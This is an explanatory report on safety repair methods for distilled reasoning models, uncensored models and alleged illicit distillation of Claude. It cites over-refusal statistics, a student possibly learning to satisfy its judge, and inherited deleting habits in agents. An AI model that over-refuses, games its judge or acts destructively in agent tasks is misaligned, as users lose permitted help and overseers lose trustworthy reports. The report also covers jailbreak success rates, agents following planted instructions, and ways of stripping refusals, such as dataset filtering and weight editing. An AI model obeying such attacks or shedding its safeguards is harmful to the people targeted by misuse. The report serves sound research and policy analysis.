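Lee and colleagues explain mathematically why a student's own text should disturb it less. Let $p$ be the unrepaired student's distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and $a$ the probability that its response is safe. Let $p_{\text{safe}}$ be its distribution over safe responses alone. If the training responses are all safe and have distribution $r$, then

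$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln a + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Suppose a student complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses in its usual style 15% of the time and refuses in a formal style 5% of the time. Its probability of refusing, $a$, is 0.20, so any safe training data must move the student by at least −ln 0.20 = 1.61. Data that keeps the student's three-to-one mix of refusal styles requires only this minimum. Data from a teacher that uses the formal style in 90% of its refusals requires another 0.95, for a total of 2.56, without making the student any safer.

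The argument has limits. The added instruction can change the student's mix of refusals, so ThinkSafe's data isn't exactly the closest possible. Lee and colleagues also note that a smaller divergence doesn't by itself guarantee better reasoning. But in one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning performance after training on data from the similarly sized 1.5B R1 student.

The table compares repairs to two R1 students. Harmful responses are averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused:

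| Repair | 7B, harmful | 7B, over-refusal | 7B, reasoning | 8B, harmful | 8B, over-refusal | 8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 1.2% | 69.2% | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 45.4% | 43.6% | 67.6% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| SafeChain | 50.5% | 0.4% | 69.3% | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 49.9% | 2.4% | 68.2% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 39.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

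ThinkSafe made both students safer with almost no loss of reasoning ability or increase in over-refusal, but the 7B student still gave harmful responses to more than a third of harmful prompts afterward. The method worked better on Qwen3-8B, another distilled model, where the average rate of harmful responses fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. SafeChain made that model less safe, raising its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Qwen3-8B was already safer on this test than the 70B R1 student that generated SafeChain's answers.

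Training the whole 7B student with STAR-1 probably makes it both safer and more overcautious than the table suggests. After STAR-1 training, the student gave unsafe responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts in Lee and colleagues' test but only 1.0% in Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues trained the whole model, while Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, which may have changed the student too little. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a STAR-1 version of the 7B student refused 36.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% in the table.

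ThinkSafe's gains depend on its refusal instruction as well as on using the student's own words. When Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own data without the instruction and applied SafeChain's five-response filter, training on the result made the model no safer. The instruction gets the student to write refusals to prompts it would otherwise answer.

Lee and colleagues assume that the student still has safety knowledge from earlier training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no such training for the R1 students. The method still worked on them. The classifier rejected only 2.9% of the 7B student's responses to harmful prompts and 0.5% of the 8B student's, so being able to follow an instruction to refuse may be enough for the method to work.

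### Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

Repair methods can also train the student on responses it writes during training, so the data changes with the student. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two such methods on Qwen3-0.6B.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The student wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a safety classifier helped score them. Each response $i$ then received an advantage based on its reward $R_i$:

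$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, none has a positive advantage, and the student learns nothing about safety from that prompt. *SAVeR²* addresses this kind of problem by first teaching the student some safety reasoning, then choosing prompts of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning.

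In the on-policy distillation version, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student that saw the refusal instruction on harmful prompts.

| Method | Harmful responses and over-refusal, average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with probability matching | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

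The method in the last row also uses logit distillation from the unrepaired student on harmless prompts, which helped preserve the student's reasoning. ThinkSafe was much faster because it generated its data only once. But this comparison used one very small model, and a larger student might gain more from the slower methods.

Another possible teacher is an earlier, safer version of the student. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation from an earlier version to recover a model's ability to follow instructions, but did not measure refusal. For the 70B R1 student, the natural teacher would be Llama 3.3 70B. Llama does not produce reasoning traces, so distilling from it might penalize the student for reasoning at all. A developer could limit this by using Llama as the teacher only on harmful prompts and the unrepaired student as the teacher on the rest.

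Preference optimization has a mixed record. Tang and Yen found that direct preference optimization (DPO) narrowed but did not remove the difference between students of opposed teachers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both the ordinary and the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B. That DPO stage was part of general training rather than an attempt to repair safety, so the result mainly shows that DPO doesn't automatically improve safety.

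Latif and colleagues also propose a repair method for developers with little computing power. The method creates 30 copies of the student with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy's responses for safety and helpfulness, and moves the student toward the changes that scored well. A penalty pulls the weights back toward their original values to protect reasoning. With only 30 training prompts, the method reduced unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, while largely preserving its mathematics score. The same AI model judged responses in training and testing, so the student may have partly learned to satisfy that judge.

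### Merging with a safer model

Merging combines the weights of two models without further training. Averaging a student with an aligned model, one that has had safety training, gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{student}} + w\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

Alternatively, a developer can isolate the changes that safety training made to a model's weights and add them to the student:

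$$v = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{student}} + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is the safety vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the aligned model also learned other things, $v$ includes those changes too.

Take a made-up model with two weights, where reasoning depends mostly on the first and refusal mostly on the second:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
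|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Aligned | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average of student and aligned | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| Student plus safety vector | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Averaging keeps only part of what each model learned. Adding the safety vector, (0.1, 0.5), brings the second weight close to the aligned model's value but barely changes the first. In a real model, the same weights affect many abilities, so the merged values may work badly together even though each original model works well.

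Merging did well in earlier work on ordinary chat models. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. For the fully fine-tuned models, it cut the average unsafety score from 22.2% to 4.3%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which merging best limited the loss of abilities from alignment training.

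Distilled reasoning models have proved harder to merge. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, combined the 7B R1 student with a safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A lower HarmBench score is safer:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B R1 student | 87.2% | 86.2% | 60.0% | 0.46 |
| Safety-tuned Qwen | 69.4% | 74.0% | 13.3% | 0.08 |
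| Averaging | 50.4% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 0.31 |
| Adding both models' changes | 62.2% | 42.8% | 6.7% | 0.40 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 69.4% | 33.3% | 0.08 |

The two simple methods left the merged model worse at mathematics than either parent and only partly repaired its safety. Another method, DARE, produced the best HarmBench score, 0.00, but that score is misleading on its own. The model's output had collapsed, so it solved only 0.5% of GSM8K problems.

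ReasonAny chooses which weight changes to keep from each model by measuring how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, using reasoning data for the student and safety data for the safety-tuned model. It keeps the student's changes where sensitivity is low and the safety-tuned model's changes where it is high, and discards changes to any weight selected from both. The resulting model matched the safety-tuned model's HarmBench score, but scored 33% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, down from the student's 60%.

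The choice of models may have made this merge unusually difficult. DeepSeek made the student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the safety-tuned model comes from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Merging doesn't always destroy reasoning. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports no collapse when reasoning models were merged with direct-answer models, and some merged models were more accurate than the reasoning model, with shorter outputs. That result concerns reasoning rather than safety.

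For merging to restore safety, the other model also has to be safe. *SafeMERGE* (2025) warns that instruction-tuned models differ in safety, and that merging a fine-tuned model with an instruction-tuned one can erase what the fine-tuned model learned. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions lowered their scores on a toxicity test.

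### Do repairs hold up?

Repairs generally protect less well against jailbreaks than against plain harmful requests. After repair, the 32B RealSafe-R1 student's StrongREJECT compliance score (0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The repaired student still complied fully with 31.8% of harmful prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, down from 49.8%.

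A harmful goal can also be spread across a long text, so that a model has to infer it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested such prompts on two versions of the 7B R1 student, one repaired with STAR-1 and the other with SafePath, which trains a student to begin its trace by thinking about safety. Both repairs improved refusal but did not make it reliable. Both also made the student overcautious, and the SafePath version refused 41.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before the repair. A model can evidently be overcautious about how a request looks and still miss a harmful purpose that it has to infer.

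There is less evidence about other languages. Jiang and colleagues tested SafeChain only on single-turn requests in English. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* describes safety-enhanced versions of R1 and all six students, but that repair was designed for Chinese, so it can't show whether a repair designed for English also works in other languages.

Further fine-tuning could undo a repair, since even harmless training data can severely weaken refusal. A student repaired by fine-tuning on safe traces has no obvious protection against this, so a developer who adapts it to a new task should test its refusals again.

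Agent tasks are a larger gap. Lee and colleagues say they did not test ThinkSafe on these tasks or on longer conversations. Better refusal of harmful requests is a poor guide to safety in agent tasks, since it might not remove inherited habits such as the deleting seen in Dang and colleagues' student models.

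## What do "uncensored" distillation datasets leave out, and with what effect?

Some developers try to remove a student's refusals. The practice began in 2023, when many developers built open chat models by fine-tuning a pretrained model such as LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers to a large set of instructions. ChatGPT had refused some of those instructions, so its students learned to refuse too. Eric Hartford, who makes open models, deleted the refusals from the data and repeated the training.

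*Uncensored Models* describes how Hartford made an uncensored version of WizardLM, a model trained on about 70,000 instructions. Hartford adapted a script that others had written for Vicuna, another student of ChatGPT, to remove answers that refused, moralized or seemed biased. Hartford then trained WizardLM-Uncensored on the remaining data, following WizardLM's original procedure as closely as possible, and later used filtered data for Dolphin, a larger family of models.

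### The case for removing refusals

Hartford agrees that public chatbots should refuse dangerous requests, but argues that people should be able to choose a different model for themselves. ChatGPT's answers, Hartford says, reflect American culture and OpenAI's judgment, but every "demographic and interest group deserves their model." Hartford adds that refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderous character, and that a model on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks, as a car or a toaster does.

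Hartford's last reason is composable alignment, which means starting with a model that follows instructions but has no built-in values, then adding the values you want. *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, QuixiAI's documentation for one version of the model, states the same aim.

Some of ChatGPT's refusals were clearly excessive. In Hartford's example, a user wants to hide the message "Meet me tonight" in a list of quotations, and ChatGPT declines to assist with espionage. Bias is harder to identify. As one reader commented on Hartford's post, someone who deletes answers they consider biased may just be replacing that bias with their own.

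Composable alignment also depends on someone adding the values afterward. Later safety training can make even a very compliant student refuse requests, but an uncensored model works without that training, so users can skip it.

### What the remaining data teaches

Deleting refusals gives a student fewer chances to learn to refuse, and can also teach it to comply. Suppose a dataset contains 100 risky prompts, of which ChatGPT refused 80 and answered 20. A student trained on all of them has the lowest loss if it refuses such prompts about 80% of the time. Once the filter deletes the 80 refusals and their prompts, only risky prompts with helpful answers remain, so the loss is lowest if the student never refuses.

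If ChatGPT had refused all 100 risky prompts, the filtered data would contain none of them, and the student's response to such prompts would depend mostly on its starting model. A student with only pretraining, like the LLaMA model that Hartford used, has little tendency to refuse, and the filtered data contains no refusals for it to learn from. An instruction-tuned student may still refuse some risky prompts, although training on ordinary instruction data can weaken that tendency, as Cao and colleagues found with Alpaca.

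*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested uncensored models and the models they came from on 55 harmful prompts. Twelve models fine-tuned on uncensored data complied 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for their starting models.

This rise can't be attributed to missing refusals alone, because Lin and colleagues count two kinds of training data as "uncensored". They found 161 datasets from which developers had removed refusals and similar content, and 398 toxic datasets, which contain harmful material. More than twice as many models had trained on the toxic datasets as on those with refusals removed.

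Their measure of compliance could also exaggerate the effect. The researchers counted a response as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, taken from scripts that strip refusals out of datasets. A student model trained on such a dataset could refuse in different words and still count as complying. But GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.71 to 4.43, so most of the increase in compliance is probably real.

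### Honest answers that the filter also removes

A model may decline because it shouldn't help or because it can't. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate groups of refusals, the second covering requests that a model lacks the information or ability to fulfill. The two are often worded similarly, so a filter that searches for stock phrases will also delete some honest statements of uncertainty or limits. The filtering scripts that Lin and colleagues examined all worked by matching phrases.

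Nobody appears to have measured how these omissions affect a student model's honesty. They could matter, since the model Gekhman and colleagues trained gave far fewer wrong answers when its training data included "I don't know" responses to unfamiliar questions.

Many of the deleted "I don't know" answers from ChatGPT would also have been accurate coming from a small student, which probably lacks most of the facts that ChatGPT lacks. They would still suit a student less well, because they reflect the gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge.

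Removing safety refusals might also more directly affect a model's willingness to admit ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one unanswerable, one harmful, and an acceptable version of each. In six models, going from an answerable prompt to an unanswerable one changed activations in much the same direction as going from a harmless prompt to a harmful one (cosine similarity 0.70 to 0.79).

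They then trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. A probe trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones also told unanswerable prompts from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. Training on answerability and testing on harmfulness gave only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If the two kinds of refusal share part of a mechanism, training that weakens one could weaken the other, but the probe results alone don't show that it does.

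A direct test would be to train copies of the same pretrained model on three versions of a dataset: the full set, one with all refusals removed, and one with only the safety refusals removed. Researchers could then ask the students about invented people or events and check whether the one trained without any refusals makes up more answers than the one trained without safety refusals.

### Editing weights and undoing political censorship

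Filtering a dataset changes what a student learns. A developer can also remove refusal from a finished model through abliteration, which edits the model's weights, without fine-tuning, to suppress the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 1,620 uncensored models made by training and 548 made by weight editing, but weight editing has since become the more common method. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, reported over 6,000 weight-edited models on the sharing site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

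One reason is Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025 that automates the editing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that developers published about 89 new uncensored models per month before its release and 338 per month afterward. Even Dolphin no longer relies only on filtered data. Its creator made a version for the AI service Venice by combining fine-tuning with weight editing, and Venice reports that this version refuses only 2.2% of the time.

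Perplexity's R1 1776, from February 2025, is also described as "uncensored", but it has a different purpose. According to the model's documentation, Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove Chinese political censorship. The company needed this for its own products, and its team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship," as eWeek reported.

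Perplexity made R1 1776 by adding answers instead of deleting refusals. According to TAAFT's *R1 1776*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 user prompts about them, and trained R1 on responses with reasoning traces. People and AI judges then checked for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. The entry doesn't cover requests for weapons or malware, so the label "uncensored" isn't evidence that R1 1776 handles those differently from R1.

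### How many uncensored models are there?

Estimates of the number of uncensored models depend on what researchers count. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so can run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels.

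Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models by July 2025, including R1 1776 and models that never had safety training. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a pretrained model and had almost 20 million downloads. Their total is therefore a poor measure of how many models have had refusals removed.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for terms such as "uncensored" and "role-play" and found 8,608 collections of model files. By September 2025, these had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users is unknown.

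Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. DeepSeek's 14B R1 student, one of the ordinary models, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

Compliance rose most for harmful instructions such as phishing scripts, from almost zero to more than 75%, and least for requests to produce biased content. But the prompts also covered subjects restricted by Chinese law. One was a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which many people wouldn't consider harmful.

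These results mostly reflect weight editing, because 15 of the 20 modified models have names that indicate edited weights and only two come from the WizardLM-Uncensored line. A fair test of Hartford's filter would compare WizardLM with WizardLM-Uncensored at the same size, on the same prompts.

### Who uses them, and for what?

Safety researchers have also used uncensored models. von Recum and colleagues note that Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a larger version of a model listed in Hartford's post, generated the harmful prompts in AdvBench. An ordinary model might have refused to write many of them. Li and colleagues later used AdvBench to measure safety losses in DeepSeek's students.

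Security companies and police also have reasons to use such models. WYSU quotes the head of an AI security company, who says these models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research, and a terrorism researcher, who suggests police could use them to simulate attacks.

The evidence on medicine mainly shows demand for uncensored models, not whether they give good medical advice. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy, and explain that sensitive questions in such fields are more likely to trigger refusals. A model that no longer refuses these questions could be especially risky in medicine if training also removed its honest "I don't know" answers.

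Fiction and sexual role-play are much more common uses. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. One role-play service reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, and users got around its rules against them.

10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Dolphin powered 30% of all the applications, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, makes it easy to install.

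Lin and colleagues had reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications by hand and considered 14 of them (6%) malicious. The two studies used different definitions and searches, so the gap isn't evidence that misuse quadrupled. Both judged applications by their code and descriptions, not by how people used them.

### Do they add to the harm?

People with harmful aims can already use pretrained models without safety training, which are freely available, or ordinary chat models, which comply with some harmful requests outright and with many of the rest when jailbroken. An uncensored model adds risk only if it helps someone do something harmful that would have been harder with these alternatives.

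*Malla* (2024), a study of early criminal services that used language models, found that two OpenAI models produced better malicious code and phishing material than two open models, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The study classed all four as uncensored, so the difference probably reflects capability rather than refusals.

Open models have become much more capable since then, so removing their refusals matters more. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, reports Anthropic's finding that the open model GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request.

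Convenience could matter too. Skilled criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but the security expert Alan Woodward, quoted by Stokel-Walker, argues that offering ready-made versions to everyone is different. The data from 10a Labs partly supports this. New applications began to increase in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, as uncensored models became easier to install through Ollama. The number of people who can run such a model may therefore matter more than the number of models.

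WYSU also describes two reported cases of attempted misuse. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that the model provided anything the person couldn't have found elsewhere.

None of these studies measures how much harm uncensored models add. The compliance rates show that uncensored models answer more harmful requests, but they don't measure how useful those answers are. The models run on private computers, so their developers can't see how people use them. Researchers could instead give the same tasks to three groups, one with an uncensored model, one with its ordinary version and one with only a search engine, and compare how much each group achieves.

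## What becomes of a developer's safeguards when outsiders distill its model?

Makers of uncensored models remove refusals on purpose, but a company that distills a competitor's model could unintentionally produce one that rarely refuses, because it collects answers to the tasks it cares about and may discard the rest. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It calls such covert, large-scale campaigns "illicit distillation" and argues that the resulting models gain Claude's abilities but not its safeguards.

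### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests mostly concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax's student models may have learned from more than one version of Claude.

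DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid such subjects. Claude wrote these replies only because DeepSeek asked for them, so a student model could learn an evasiveness from Claude that Claude doesn't normally show.

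In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and believe the Chinese government probably knew.

The same month, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies. Its list leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gives totals for five of the seven, but over periods of very different lengths, so the last column converts them to rough daily averages:

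| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is by far the largest, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. In those two weeks, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

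Anthropic reports that Z.ai used most of its exchanges with Claude during ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected, so not every exchange became a training example. Z.ai also had Claude write tasks and score training data. The totals come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and Anthropic competes with these companies.

### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

Some of the exchanges came from the companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from people using its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, then replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data.

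These customers had no way of knowing that another company was receiving their data. One request, from someone handling data from a Russian defense agency, exposed working credentials for a government database. The conversations Xiaomi replayed included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users.

A student trained on forwarded customer requests could be safer than one trained on coding tasks. Customers sometimes ask for harmful things, so these exchanges are more likely to include refusals the student can learn from, unless the company filters out the refusals. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused.

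The practice could also spoil a safety test, because a researcher who sends harmful prompts to Moonshot's online service might be measuring Claude's refusals instead of Kimi's. Testing a downloaded copy of Kimi avoids this problem.

### Do the advisory's dates fit?

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September).

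The agencies may be counting later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as R1-0528 from May 2025 and V3.1 from August. That would explain most of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after both versions and after the period the agencies give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1, but the newer Claude models are too recent to explain the safety results for R1 or the six students DeepSeek released with it.

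The two September accounts also differ on Claude Fable 5. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic describes only one company targeting Fable, Z.ai, which gave up.

DeepSeek had partly answered the charge of copying before the 2026 accusations. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it did not include them intentionally. The statement doesn't mention Claude, and it covers pretraining, whereas most of the alleged distillation would have happened in later stages, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions.

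### What does Anthropic claim about safeguards?

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards." By September, it stated as fact that its safeguards "do not transfer." In October, it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards."

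Anyone with access to a released model can check the October claim, which is about what companies did before releasing their models. The earlier claims are much harder to test from outside because they concern the effect of distillation itself.

Whether the September claim is true depends on what counts as a safeguard. Claude's classifiers and account checks sit outside its weights, so training on its answers can't copy them. But Claude also learned to refuse during its training, and a student model can learn this too if its own training data includes refusals. For example, Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. The claim that safeguards "do not transfer" therefore needs evidence when it is applied to learned refusals.

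Anthropic has published little on this question. Its February post presents no test of a distilled model. In September, Anthropic cited its own research for the related claim that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the training data contains little about either subject. It gave no figures and did not name the models or describe the method.

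Controlled experiments suggest that both claims are plausible. Better general reasoning should help with many subjects, including dangerous ones. Whether the student model refuses depends much more on the prompts in the dataset, and the companies mostly collected answers about coding, tool use and reasoning, which rarely call for a refusal. A company that wants solved problems would also have reason to discard refusals as failed attempts. Its dataset would then resemble Hartford's filtered data, even if the company didn't want an uncensored model.

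The effect is plausible, but we don't know how large it is. To measure it, Anthropic would need to report how often three models comply with harmful requests: Claude without its classifiers, the student before distillation, and the student afterward. Anthropic has evidently distilled models for its own research, so it may already be able to run this test.

### A medical model copied through its answers

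*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, a study from December 2025, makes both comparisons on a much smaller scale. The researchers used only the answers of the medical model Meditron-7B, as an outsider would. They trained a Llama 3 8B student on 25,000 harmless questions and answers, then tested it on adversarial prompts. The student gave unsafe responses to 86% of them, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for Llama before distillation.

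The student was therefore less safe than both its teacher and its own starting model. However, the teacher, Meditron-7B, was unsafe on two thirds of the prompts, so it had little safety to pass on. Training on harmless answers can also weaken refusal regardless of who wrote them, as Cao and colleagues found with Alpaca. The result is a reason to be careful about copying a model from harmless answers alone, but it is weak evidence of what happens with a teacher as cautious as Claude.

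### Independent tests of the accused companies' models

Government institutes have tested several models from the accused companies. The tests measure how readily the released models refuse requests, but not how much distillation changed that.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published results for three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek itself also found that jailbreaks made the original R1 far less safe.

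Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits step by step and contained no openly malicious wording.

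GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on AI agents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI compared two different kinds of system. It ran the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights with no extra protection, because anyone who hosts these models can do the same. This is a fair way to compare what a user can get from each model, but it can't show whether GLM-5.2 learned to refuse less well than Claude, since classifiers may have blocked some of the requests to the American models.

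In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to develop exploits and to attack a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying either task, and it completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had turned off the outer safeguards of the American models they also tested, to measure those models' full abilities, so the results can't be used to compare how willing the models are to help.

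Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A simple jailbreak raised that rate to as high as 99.4%. A test that used only direct requests would have made the model look very safe.

There is less government evidence on Alibaba's Qwen models. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included Qwen3-Next-80B only in a comparison of political censorship. Li and colleagues ranked the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B among the three safest of 32 open models. The model predates Alibaba's 2026 campaign, so its good result doesn't show how safe the later Qwen models are.

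Slow publication is one reason for the gaps. A former US official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

### Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is Anthropic's main example of a distilled model with weak safeguards. Anthropic reports that before GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai collected answers to cybersecurity challenges from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If so, Claude was not the main teacher for these skills, and GLM-5.3 might never have had the chance to learn the missing refusals from Claude.

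Z.ai disputes that its model lacks safeguards. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company says it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also delayed publishing the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

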